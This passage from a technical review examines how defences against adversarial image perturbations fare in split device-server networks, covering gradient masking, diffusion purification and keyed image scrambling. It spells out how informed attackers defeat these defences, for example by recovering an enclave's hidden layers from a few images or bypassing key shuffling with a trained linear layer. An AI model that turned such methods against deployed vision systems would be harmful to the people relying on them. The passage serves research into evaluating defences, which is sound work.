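| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | BPDA | 55% |

The rows cover different datasets and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Defense-GAN's 55% also overstates its robustness. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs by searching over the generator's inputs instead of pixels. A perfect version of the defence would pass these images through unchanged. Defense-GAN survived some attacks only because its search for a similar image is imprecise.

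The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and the attacks could not push their accuracy below what their papers had claimed. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Adding thermometer encoding had apparently raised this to 80%, but under BPDA the combination kept only 30%, less than adversarial training alone, because the network had learned to resist an attack weakened by the encoding's gradient masking.

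### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks such as FGSM do more damage than repeated-step attacks such as PGD. A repeated attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well unless it gets stuck.
- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows.
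- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sixth sign, a large gap between two reasonable one-step attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses a more direct test. It replaced the gradient of one image-compression defence with random noise, and the defence looked about as robust as before, so the real gradient had evidently been giving the attack no useful information.

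Defence papers still use the original checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, reports three of them. But passing them proves little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide, warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy its whole checklist, and asks researchers to design new attacks against each defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that no single procedure yet detects masking in all types of system.

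### Masking one half of a split network

In a split network, it matters which half contains the masking. The head-only attack doesn't use the tail, so masking the tail's gradients doesn't change the perturbation the attacker computes.

Masking the head's gradients puts the defence in the part of the model the attacker can read. The attacker can run the real masking step in the forward pass and use a smooth replacement in the backward pass, which is all BPDA requires. Randomness doesn't help much either if the attacker knows how the device makes its random choices. The head-only attack already averages over many images to find one perturbation that works on most of them, and it can average over random transformations too.

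Some masking defences can at least be applied without the complete model. Compressing or resizing an image takes no knowledge of the network's parameters, so the owner of a sealed device could do it. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN need an image generator, which the defender can train without the classifier. The defender could apply random pruning to whichever layers they control. Thermometer encoding is harder to apply because it changes the format of the first layer's input, so someone has to train the network to accept it.

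The defender needs the whole network to test a masking defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends giving attacks end-to-end access to the full defence. A defender with only the head can measure how far an attack moves the features, using BPDA or EOT if necessary, but not how often the final answer changes. They could therefore install a masking defence and be unable to tell that it had failed.

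### Withholding the tail as a form of masking

Splitting a network and keeping the tail secret has much the same effect as gradient masking. The attacker can't run PGD on the real loss, but every adversarial example still works. If PGD fails because the attacker lacks the tail, the defender can't infer from that failure how many errors the network makes.

The one real difference between ordinary gradient masking and a hidden tail is that anyone with the parameters can undo the masking by calculation, but an attacker cannot calculate a tail that stays on a secure server. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a network's weights secret, but argue that a convincing test should still let the attacker know the architecture and training method and submit queries. A secret tail has some value by this standard, but a fair test has to include attackers who find a substitute for the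 missing gradient. The head-only attack uses such a substitute, and against it a secret tail mainly prevented the attacker from choosing which errors the network made.

Hiding the head instead has also looked effective against attackers who made little effort to get around the defence. Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, studied devices that each hold a copy of the whole network. Their system, PELTA, puts the first layers in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the device's user cannot inspect. The attacker can then compute ∇_zL but not J(x), the reverse of what an attacker who sees only the head can compute. Queyrut and colleagues call PELTA a gradient masking scheme.

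For ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, the enclave held only 1.34% of the model. Keeping that part in the enclave raised accuracy under PGD from 1.2% to 99.2% on CIFAR-10 images that the network normally classified correctly. Under APGD, a stronger version that adjusts its step size and can return to the best point found so far, accuracy rose from 0% to 90.6%. ResNet-56, a smaller convolutional network, reached only 57.1% under APGD.

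The attacker in these tests made little effort to replace the missing factor, and only stretched the gradient at the first visible layer to the size of the image with a randomly initialised filter. A proper BPDA attack would train an approximation of the hidden layers, which Queyrut and colleagues leave for future work. The ResNet-56 results also show the first warning sign, because FGSM reduced accuracy to 75.6%, while PGD reduced it only to 81.3% and a version of PGD with momentum only to 95.9%.

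For the vision transformers, an attacker could probably do far better with simple algebra. The hidden layers cut the image into patches, multiply each patch by the same matrix and add a fixed offset for each position. The result has to leave the enclave because it is the input to the visible layers. If the attacker can read the results for two images, subtracting one from the other cancels the offsets. A 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 values, so 768 independent differences determine the matrix. A 224 × 224 image contains 196 patches, so comparing one image with four others gives 784 differences. Five well-chosen images would then reveal J(x) for the hidden layers and restore the full white-box attack.

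In a split network, an enclave around the head would hide both factors of the gradient from the device's user. A head with several nonlinear layers would be hard to recover algebraically, but the user could still record images and their features and train a surrogate for the head. Queyrut and colleagues also acknowledge that PELTA offers no protection against black-box attacks, which don't use the hidden quantities.

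### Early exits and the claim that splitting helps

*Split Edge-Cloud Neural Networks for Better Adversarial Robustness* (Douch, Abid and colleagues, 2024) reports that split networks are more robust than standard ones. The split networks had 1% to 10% higher accuracy under attack, and a verification tool certified robustness on 4 to 10 times as many images. Average inference time fell by 75%.

This doesn't contradict the argument that splitting leaves a network's errors in place, because Douch and colleagues use "split" for a network with early exits, which are small classifiers attached to intermediate layers. If the first classifier is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's prediction and skips the later layers. Such a network computes a different function from the original even on a single machine, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of dividing the layers between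 machines.

The certification result may also overstate the gain in robustness. The certification tool, auto_LiRPA, computes a range for each layer's outputs that covers every perturbation within the budget. It certifies an image if the correct class scores highest throughout the final range. The ranges usually become looser with each layer, so a network that produces its output after fewer layers may be easier to certify without having many fewer adversarial examples. That would be consistent with the much smaller gain in accuracy under attack.

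Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Efficiency and Safety* that early exits make verification harder because the network's path depends on the input. An attacker can exploit this by making the first exit confident in a wrong answer, or by lowering its confidence so that the image continues to a weaker exit. The decision to stop also has no useful gradient, which complicates attacks. Douch and colleagues tested their defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one without gradients. Their abstract mentions no adaptive attack aimed at the exits. If none was run, the gain of 1% to 10% could be partly due to masking.

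Hiding the tail also fails to protect images that take an early exit on the device. An attacker who extracts the head gets a complete classifier for those images and can compute the gradient of its loss.

### When one device exposes the others

An adversarial example that works on one device also works on others that run the same model. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied phone apps that contain a whole network. An attacker can unpack one copy and use it to attack every other user. The same applies to cameras that share a head.

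Their defence, VeilNN, gives each user a different version of the network. Some of its changes disguise the structure without affecting the output, such as adding neurons whose contributions cancel or dividing a layer in two. These may make the original network harder to recover, but they can't stop an adversarial example from working on other users' versions, because they leave the function unchanged. Only changes that affect the output can do that. To make them, VeilNN breaks a layer's weights into components of different strengths and alters the strengths at random, differently for each user.

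An attacker who had the original network fooled the users' versions 80.03% of the time, compared with 45.51% for an attacker who had only another user's version. Across five attacks, the defence stopped an average of 49.19% of attempts on other devices. At the recommended settings, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 3.3% on average.

Adversarial training stopped 0% of attempts in the same comparison, probably because of how the experiment counts success. If every device has the same network, any image that fools one will fool them all, however hard it was to find. The experiment measures whether attacks spread, so its results don't reflect the benefit of a defence that makes them rarer in the first place.

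VeilNN leaves the exposed device open to a white-box attack. It may also be weaker against an attacker who has unpacked several devices. The only adaptive test was a transfer attack called Ghost, which still succeeded more than half the time. EOT suggests a stronger attack, which would compute the gradient on each stolen version and average the results. The attacker wouldn't need to match layers across versions, because every version takes the same image as input. The random changes should partly cancel, leaving a direction closer to the original network's gradient, and attacks based on the original network were the most successful.

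The same idea could protect a fleet of cameras from an attacker who takes one apart, if each camera had a slightly different head. The server would then need either one tail that accepts features from every head or a matching tail for each. Zhang and colleagues did not test a split network, and only someone with both halves could measure how much such a scheme would reduce accuracy.

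## Input pre-processing: cleaning the image before the head sees it

A pre-processing defence changes the image and leaves the network alone. It puts a step g in front of the head, so that the system computes

tail(head(g(x + δ))).

The pre-processor g is meant to remove the perturbation δ and keep the picture. It can be built without the network's parameters, so it appeals to anyone who holds only part of a model. *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) uses pre-processing for phones, cars and drones partly because the alternatives require full access to the classifier, which is often proprietary.

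### Fixed transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs:

- Cropping cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels out of a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of 8 levels instead of 256.
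- JPEG compression (at quality 75 out of 100) discards some of the fine detail.
- Total variation minimisation drops pixels at random, each with a probability of one half, and builds the smoothest image that fits the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 × 5 pixels, taking the closest matches from a database of a million patches of unaltered photographs.

Such steps can remove less of a perturbation than they seem to. When pixel values are rounded to 8 levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 brightness steps apart. If the original values are evenly spread and an attacker raises each by 8 steps, about 78% still round to the same level and the other 22% jump by 36, so the average change is still 8. Rounding makes the perturbation patchy, which can spoil an attack that didn't account for it, but an attacker who knows the levels can concentrate on values close to a rounding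 boundary.

Guo and colleagues first tested an attacker who had access to a ResNet-50 but did not know the transformation. The network classified 76% of ordinary images correctly, and the attacks made it misclassify nearly all of them. Cropping raised accuracy under attack to 40–60%, and total variation minimisation and quilting raised it to 30–40%.

They then retrained the network on transformed images. With quilting, it classified about 65% of the attacked images correctly. However, the attacker had computed those perturbations on the old network, so the defender had changed both the network and the image. When the attacker used the retrained network, accuracy with quilting fell to between 31% and 40%, about where it had been before. Retraining did limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, 70% of which the network classified correctly with quilting.

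In all these tests the attacker was unaware of the transformation. Guo and colleagues expected the random transformations to hold up better against an informed attacker, but Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero. Informed attacks continue to succeed in newer settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked AI agents that view web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% under an attack that didn't account for it and 8.3% under one that did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the numbers are rough, but the drop is too large to be chance.

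Small networks suited to devices may benefit even less from pre-processing. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) applied six simple transformations to images altered by FGSM, a one-step attack that was not adapted to them. At the smallest attack budget, the best transformation restored the right answer for 52% of images on ResNet-50 but only 26% on MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. At larger budgets, none restored more than 9% on MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues attribute the difference to MobileNetV2 processing each channel separately, but this is still a guess because they tested only three networks and one attack.

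### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification replaces the fixed transformation with an image generator. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time.

DiffPure does not start from pure noise. It first adds a limited amount to the incoming image x′:

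x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n,

where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. The classifier needs no retraining, and the diffusion model never sees an adversarial example during its own training.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise makes the noisy versions of clean and attacked images statistically more alike. But noise also destroys the object in the picture, and their bound on the distance between the purified image and the original grows with the amount added, so the defender has to find a level in between. In the main tests, Nie and colleagues ran the noising process for a tenth of its full length on CIFAR-10 and a little longer on ImageNet.

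With the usual noise schedule, a tenth of the diffusion process adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps, five times the largest change an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make to a pixel value. But the attacker chooses the changes to all 3,072 values so that they work together. Measured along that combined direction, the shift is √3072 × 8, or about 440 steps, which is roughly ten times the noise. The noise therefore hides the perturbation in any single pixel without erasing it from the whole image. The defence also depends on the diffusion model filling in natural detail instead of restoring the perturbation, and an attacker can look for perturbations that the model restores.

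In its first results, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, an ordinary ResNet-50 behind DiffPure kept 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

### The numbers after better attacks

To attack DiffPure properly, an attacker must compute a gradient through every denoising step. Each step runs a large network, and ordinary back-propagation stores the intermediate results from every step, which soon exhausts the memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

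Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient more simply. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so they back-propagated through a shortened version and used the resulting gradient to attack the full defence. Where the full defence fitted in memory, they differentiated it directly. They also averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each attack step. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

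| Defence | Type | Earlier attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Diffusion model | Adjoint gradients | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | Diffusion model | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | Related denoising model | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | Image reconstruction without diffusion | BPDA | 47.18% | 0% |

After this correction, DiffPure no longer beats adversarial training. The adversarially trained classifiers of the same kind that Nie and colleagues used for comparison kept between 59% and 65% accuracy.

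Three of the earlier tests had used BPDA and assumed that the defence leaves the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works on JPEG and blurring but not on diffusion. A compressed photograph is nearly the same as the original, so the assumption is nearly true, but a diffusion model redraws parts of the picture even when nobody has attacked it. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives further reasons why automated attacks had failed on purifiers: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use, and randomness.

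Later tests broadly confirm the lower figure. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the improved attacks were insufficient. In its tests of DiffPure at 8/255, more noise raised accuracy under attack from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.38% to 87.89%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also computes exact gradients through the purifier and classifier together, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls DiffPure the standard diffusion defence for images but describes it as breakable by attacks of this kind.

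Even these figures may overstate robustness, because many tests purify each adversarial image only once. The noise is random, so an image that fails to fool the classifier the first time may succeed the second. If the classifier is right after 90% of purifications, for example, the chance that it is right ten times in a row is only 35%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism and adds that averaging gradients over many random draws can weaken an attack. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that a gradient attack mainly steers the diffusion model, so that the purifier produces adversarial images. According to *DiffBreak*, the defence collapses once repeated submissions are counted. A camera that purifies 30 frames a second gives an attacker ten tries in a third of a second, although this matters only if one wrong frame is enough to cause harm.

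### How much of the model the defender needs

Running a pre-processing defence does not take the complete model, but other parts of the defender's job need more of the network.

Someone first has to choose the JPEG quality or the amount of noise, and too strong a setting lowers accuracy. Measuring that loss requires the model's final answers on labelled images, but not its parameters. A party that has only the head can measure only how much the processing changes the features, which, as in the stop-sign example, is a poor guide to the final answer.

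Retraining the classifier on processed images, as Guo and colleagues did, normally means adjusting every layer. A party that holds only half of the model can adjust only that half, and needs the other party to supply the gradients or features.

As with gradient masking, testing robustness is the most demanding part, because it needs gradients through the processor, the head and the tail together. When Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack, which uses only a model's outputs, it kept 85.42% accuracy. Lee and Kim's gradient-based attack reduced this to 46.84% at the same budget. A defender who could only query the system could therefore have deployed it believing it was almost twice as robust as it was.

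| Party | Run the processor | Tune it on final answers | Retrain on processed images | Test with full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the whole model | Yes, on devices it manages | Yes | Yes, all layers | Yes |
| Device owner with only the head | Yes | If the server returns answers | Head only, with gradients from the server | Only if the server returns the gradient at the features |
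| User of a sealed device | If the device accepts image files | If the device or server shows answers | No | No |
| Server with only the tail | No, it never receives the image | Only with the device's help | Tail only, if devices send features of processed images | No, unless the device completes the gradient |

A company that trained the whole network can do everything in the first row before it ships any cameras. The claim that pre-processing needs the complete model is therefore partly valid only for the other parties.

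### The processor sits on the attacker's side of the split

The processor has to run on the device because it comes before the head. An attacker who has taken over the device can switch the processor off or alter the image it produces. The server receives only features and has no obvious way to detect either. The table leaves out this problem, which affects the owner too.

A more interesting case is the attacker who takes one camera apart in order to fool others of the same model. The other cameras still run the processor, but the attacker now has a copy and can add it to the head-only attack of Rossolini and colleagues:

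minimise the average over images x of cos(head(g(x)), head(g(x + δ))), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The stolen camera contains everything in this formula. For JPEG or rounding, the attacker can use BPDA to approximate the gradient of g, and for a diffusion model they can back-propagate through a shortened version, as Lee and Kim did. They need to do this computation only once and can use a rented server, whereas the camera has to purify every frame.

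Khalili and colleagues consider a white-box attack on a mobile system less realistic because it requires physical access to the device. They also argue that anyone with such access could do something worse than submit altered images. Their argument is reasonable if each device is unique, but much less so for a product that anyone can buy. Purification works very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it. When Nie and colleagues used DiffPure on adversarial CIFAR-10 images made for the bare classifier, accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as without an attack.

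Pre-processing might also make the original head-only perturbations less effective, since some of them consist of fine patterns that blurring and JPEG compression tend to weaken. An attacker who knew this could use coarser patterns. The adaptive attack in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* included a perturbation of this kind.

There appears to be no published test of pre-processing in a split network, so the argument here rests on mechanism rather than measurement. The nearest experiment, *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), uses two complete networks. A small classifier on the device labels the image when its confidence is high and otherwise sends it to a larger classifier in the cloud. The attacker lowers the small classifier's confidence so that every image goes to the cloud and the service slows down for everyone.

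The attack raised the share of images the device sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. Gu and colleagues then tried twelve pre-processing settings, including JPEG compression, rounding, noise, filtering and random resizing. When the attacker ignored the processing, the best setting lowered the share to 85.6%. When the attacker used BPDA or averaged over the random choices, no setting kept it below 99.8%. Even without an attack, the processing lowered the accuracy of the device's classifier by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

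The attacker in this experiment needed only what was on the device, so the experiment is a fair guide to how the processor itself would fare. It is a weaker guide to the rest of a split network, because the confidence score the attacker targeted was also on the device. An attacker with only a head can't see the quantity they want to change.

None of these methods has any effect on the second route of attack, in which the attacker alters the features instead of the image.

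### What one purification costs

The fixed transformations add almost no processing time. Mukta and colleagues measured 0.02 milliseconds per image for bit-depth reduction and 0.74 for JPEG compression, compared with 390 for MobileNetV2 on the same processor.

Diffusion is much slower. Nie and colleagues found that ResNet-50 took 0.062 seconds to classify an ImageNet picture on a V100, a data-centre graphics card, and 17.14 seconds when DiffPure purified the picture first. Purification alone took about as long as running the complete network 275 times.

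Purification is even slower relative to the head alone. Suppose the device runs ResNet-50 up to the end of its first block of layers, as in the earlier bandwidth example. Going by the layer sizes, this head does about a fifth of the network's multiplications. If time is proportional to multiplications, the head takes about 0.012 seconds on the same card, and one purification takes roughly 1,400 times as long. The device would offload 0.05 seconds of work but add 17 seconds of purification.

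Researchers have made purification much faster since then. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls the many denoising steps a critical bottleneck, and uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, to reduce the time they take. LightPure adds noise once and removes it in a single pass through a generator. Khalili and colleagues ran it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer used in robots and cameras. It took about 200 milliseconds per image, roughly a tenth as long as DiffPure. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by about 4 points.

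At 200 milliseconds per image, a camera could purify five frames a second, which is still slow for a device that needs to split its network in the first place. The CIFAR-10 images in this test were only 32 × 32 pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels. Across the purifiers tested, purification added between about 4 and more than 50 times the latency of classification alone. LightPure's generator has 45.6 million parameters and takes up 174 MB, while the complete CIFAR-10 classifier it protects has 0.86 million and takes up 3.3 MB. The generator is also about 200 times the size of the ResNet-50 head.

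A faster defence can also be easier to attack. DiffPure was hard to attack partly because its denoising process was long, whereas the gradient through a single pass fits easily in memory. In their own white-box tests, which used full gradients, Khalili and colleagues found CIFAR-10 much harder to defend than a set of traffic signs.

Running the purifier on the server would spare the client the computation, but the client would then have to send the server the image. That would give up the privacy that splitting was meant to provide, and there would be little reason not to run the whole network on the server.

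## Dataset encryption: training on images scrambled with a secret key

Pre-processing fails against an informed attacker partly because the attacker can copy the processor or use the usual BPDA shortcut, which treats the processor as if it did nothing. Dataset encryption is meant to prevent both. The defender scrambles every image with a secret key, during training and before each prediction, so the network learns to recognise only images scrambled in that way. An attacker without the key can't reproduce the scrambling, and the scrambled image looks too unlike the original for the BPDA shortcut to work.

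In split inference, "encryption" more often means cryptography that lets a server compute on data it cannot read. That protects privacy, but it has no effect on adversarial examples.

### Cryptography hides the features but keeps the errors

With homomorphic encryption, the device encrypts the features z, the server runs the tail on the encrypted numbers, and the device decrypts the result. The method is useful because

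decrypt(tail(encrypt(z))) = tail(z).

If the image was altered, then z = head(x + δ) and the decrypted answer is tail(head(x + δ)) = f(x + δ), the same wrong answer the unencrypted network gives. Practical schemes round numbers and approximate some operations, which changes f slightly but gives no reason to expect fewer errors.

Secret sharing has the same property. In *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025), the device adds a random mask to the features and sends the result to two servers that must not collude. Each server holds a share of the function, and their outputs add up to the true output. Suppose the tail in the earlier stop-sign example reads z₁, which is 0.6 for the unaltered image. One server might return 7.1 and the other −6.5. If an attacker lowers z₁ to 0.3, the servers might return 2.9 and −2.6. Neither number is meaningful alone, but their sum is 0.3, which is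 below the threshold of 0.45, so the system misses the sign.

According to *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026), cryptographic methods increase the computation in split learning by orders of magnitude, which makes them unsuitable for weak devices. Khan and colleagues use secret sharing only for the server's layers because training a whole network with it is still impractical. Even with this restriction, the device has to send its masked features to both servers, which for uncompressed ResNet-50 features means 6.4 MB per image, or about 5 seconds at 10 Mbps. A server that can't read the features also can't easily check them for signs of tampering.

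### Scrambling each block with a key

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) describes the best-known keyed defence. The defender cuts each image into small square blocks and scrambles the values in each block. A block of 4 × 4 pixels has 48 values, 16 for each of the three colours. The key determines the scrambling pattern, which is the same for every block of every image. The blocks stay in place, so the network can still use the overall layout. With an earlier scheme that shuffled pixels across the whole image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 65%.

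AprilPyone and Kiya tested three kinds of pattern:

- Pixel shuffling rearranges the 48 values.
- Bit flipping picks half of the values and replaces each value v with 255 − v.
- FFX encryption picks half of the values and replaces each with a number from 0 to 999, using a secret lookup table.

They then trained the network on the scrambled images with the ordinary labels. The table gives accuracy without an attack and the success rate of PGD at 8/255 on images that the network had classified correctly. The last column gives the success rate after the attacker searched for the key.

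| Pattern (4 × 4 blocks) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | PGD success | ImageNet accuracy | PGD success | Success after key search, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45% | 100% | 73.70% | 100% | – |
| Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% | 72.41% | 5.69% | 3.70% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 4.64% | 72.63% | 6.56% | 77.76% |
| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 1.96% | 72.18% | 3.77% | 3.27% |

With FFX encryption, the network kept 91.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 46.44% for a network that had undergone a fast form of adversarial training. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but lacked the encrypted network's key. With only that network's parameters and the encryption algorithm, the attacker scrambled images with a key of their own, so PGD computed gradients for a different system from the one under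 attack.

### Finding the key, or doing without it

There are 48!, or about 10⁶¹, ways to shuffle a 4 × 4 block, and about 3 × 10¹³ ways to choose which half of the values to flip. That is too many to guess at random, so AprilPyone and Kiya also tried improving a guess step by step. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the network becomes more accurate on a batch of 128 images. Going through all 1,128 pairs ten times was enough to break bit flipping, probably because each correct entry raises accuracy a little, so the attacker can tell when the guess improves. The same search did not help against the other two patterns.

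Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke pixel shuffling without looking for the key at all. They placed a single linear layer h in front of the stolen network f and trained only that layer, using ordinary images and their labels:

minimise the average of L(f(h(x)), y) over the parameters of h.

The new layer h learns to turn ordinary images into inputs the network f can classify. The attacker then runs PGD on f(h(x)), which contains nothing secret, and submits the resulting images to the real system. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from about 97% to 0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

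Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence, LINAC, which is harder to bypass. It fits a small neural network to each image, starting from secret random parameters, and passes that network's internal values to the classifier. They tried 100,000 wrong keys, and the best gave 57% accuracy, against 93% for the right one. Under the strongest single type of attack, LINAC kept about 35% accuracy at 8/255. They don't claim that the classifier is robust. Scrambling one small CIFAR-10 image also takes as much computation as running their large classifier, so LINAC is a poor fit for a device that can't run a whole network.

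The bypass requires the classifier's parameters, but other attacks require only its outputs. In the black-box tests by AprilPyone and Kiya, the attacker's queries were scrambled with the attacker's own key, so the outputs were those of a system using the wrong key. A real camera applies the correct key to every image it captures. Anyone who can show it images and read the results can therefore attack the correctly keyed system with a method such as *Square Attack* (2019), which tries random changes to an image and keeps those that help the attack.

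Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled 16 × 16 blocks. It classified 97.69% of ordinary images correctly, and between 93% and 98% under three gradient attacks that lacked the key. Under Square Attack, which is a black-box attack, its accuracy fell to 0.43%. A black-box attack doing far more damage than white-box ones is one warning sign of gradient masking.

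Averaging the outputs of four transformers with different keys barely helped, leaving accuracy under Square Attack at 1.54%. Iijima and colleagues then had the system randomly average either all four outputs or only three of them for each query. This raised accuracy to 76.50%, because the attacker could no longer tell whether a small change in the output came from the perturbation or from the random choice. But there are only five possible combinations, so an attacker could remove much of the randomness by submitting each image several times and averaging the answers, though this would take more queries. In a split system, the ensemble would also need four heads on the device and four sets of features sent over the link.

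Training on data encrypted with a secret key has worked better in a system that isn't split. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied the network that identifies file types in Gmail so that each attachment goes to the right malware scanner. The network was public, and changing 13 bytes of a file fooled it 90% of the time. They trained a private version on bytes that had gone through one round of the AES cipher with a secret key. An attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence, which adds less than a microsecond per file.

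Nasr and colleagues say that a white-box attacker, or one with a large query budget, could still succeed, and they don't know whether the method would work on harder tasks. The important difference from split inference is that Gmail keeps the key on Google's servers, where it receives the whole file and scrambles it. In a split network the device has to do the scrambling, like any other pre-processing, so the key has to be there too.

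### How the first layer absorbs the key

Shuffling has a further weakness, which matters a good deal when the attacker can read the head. Take a block of four pixels with values (10, 20, 30, 40) and one unit of the first layer with weights (2, −1, 5, 3). The unit's output is

2·10 − 1·20 + 5·30 + 3·40 = 270.

Now let the key put the third pixel first, then the fourth, the second and the first. The block becomes (30, 40, 20, 10). If the weights are rearranged in the same way, to (5, 3, −1, 2), the output is

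5·30 + 3·40 − 1·20 + 2·10 = 270.

Shuffling the pixels does not change the first layer's output if its weights are rearranged to match, so later layers are unaffected. In matrix form, if P is the shuffle and W holds the weights, the scrambled block is Px and the rearranged weights are WPᵀ. Their product is WPᵀPx = Wx, because PᵀP cancels.

In *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026) used this cancellation to hide images from a server. They shuffled the pixels in each patch and rearranged the first layer of an existing object detector to match, without retraining it. On COCO, the smallest detector's score fell from 51.4 to 50.1 out of 100, a loss they attribute to JPEG compression. When they shuffled the images but left the detector unchanged, the score was 0.035.

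This shuffling is convenient for privacy but provides no defence against adversarial examples. The shuffled system computes the same function of the original image as the unshuffled one, so every adversarial example for the unshuffled system still works.

Because of this cancellation, anyone who has both the original and the rearranged weights can also work out the key. In the four-pixel example, an attacker who knows that the original weights were (2, −1, 5, 3) and finds (5, 3, −1, 2) in the device can read off the order. A real first layer has many units, so each pixel position has a long list of weights that identifies it. Sueyoshi and colleagues started from published detectors, so anyone with the rearranged version could make the comparison.

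Retraining on scrambled images changes the weights, so the match is no longer exact. First-layer weights in image networks usually vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker could still search for the pixel arrangement that makes them smooth again. How well this would work on a retrained head is an open question, but a single linear layer has succeeded against pixel shuffling, which suggests that the network's later layers learn much the same thing with or without the key.

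### What the defender needs

A defender who has only the head can make the model handle shuffled images exactly as it handled the originals by rearranging the first layer's weights. This doesn't require the tail, labels or training, but it gives no protection. To get a network that makes different errors from the original, the defender has to retrain on scrambled images, which requires labelled data and the gradient of the final loss.

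MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, accept that adaptive attacks can bypass the original keyed defence, and propose a variant that needs less training. They froze the middle of a published ImageNet network and retrained only the first layer and the final classifier, for a single pass through the data. With one key, accuracy fell from 80.15% to 71.98%. It was 70.65% under perturbations from an attacker who had retrained a copy of the same network with a guessed key. These were transfer attacks by an attacker who had neither the secret first layer nor the keyed system's outputs.

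In the usual split, the first layer is on the device and the classifier is on the server, so both parties must take part in this retraining. In the U-shaped arrangement, the device holds both the first layer and the classifier, so its owner could add a keyed defence if the server passed gradients back through its frozen middle layers. This is an exception to the claim that the defender needs the complete model, although the defence is weak.

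The key also has to stay secret for as long as the network is in use. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the defender can replace a key by retraining the model. In a split system, the server would then need new parameters, and every device that shares the old key would need an update.

### When the attacker has the device

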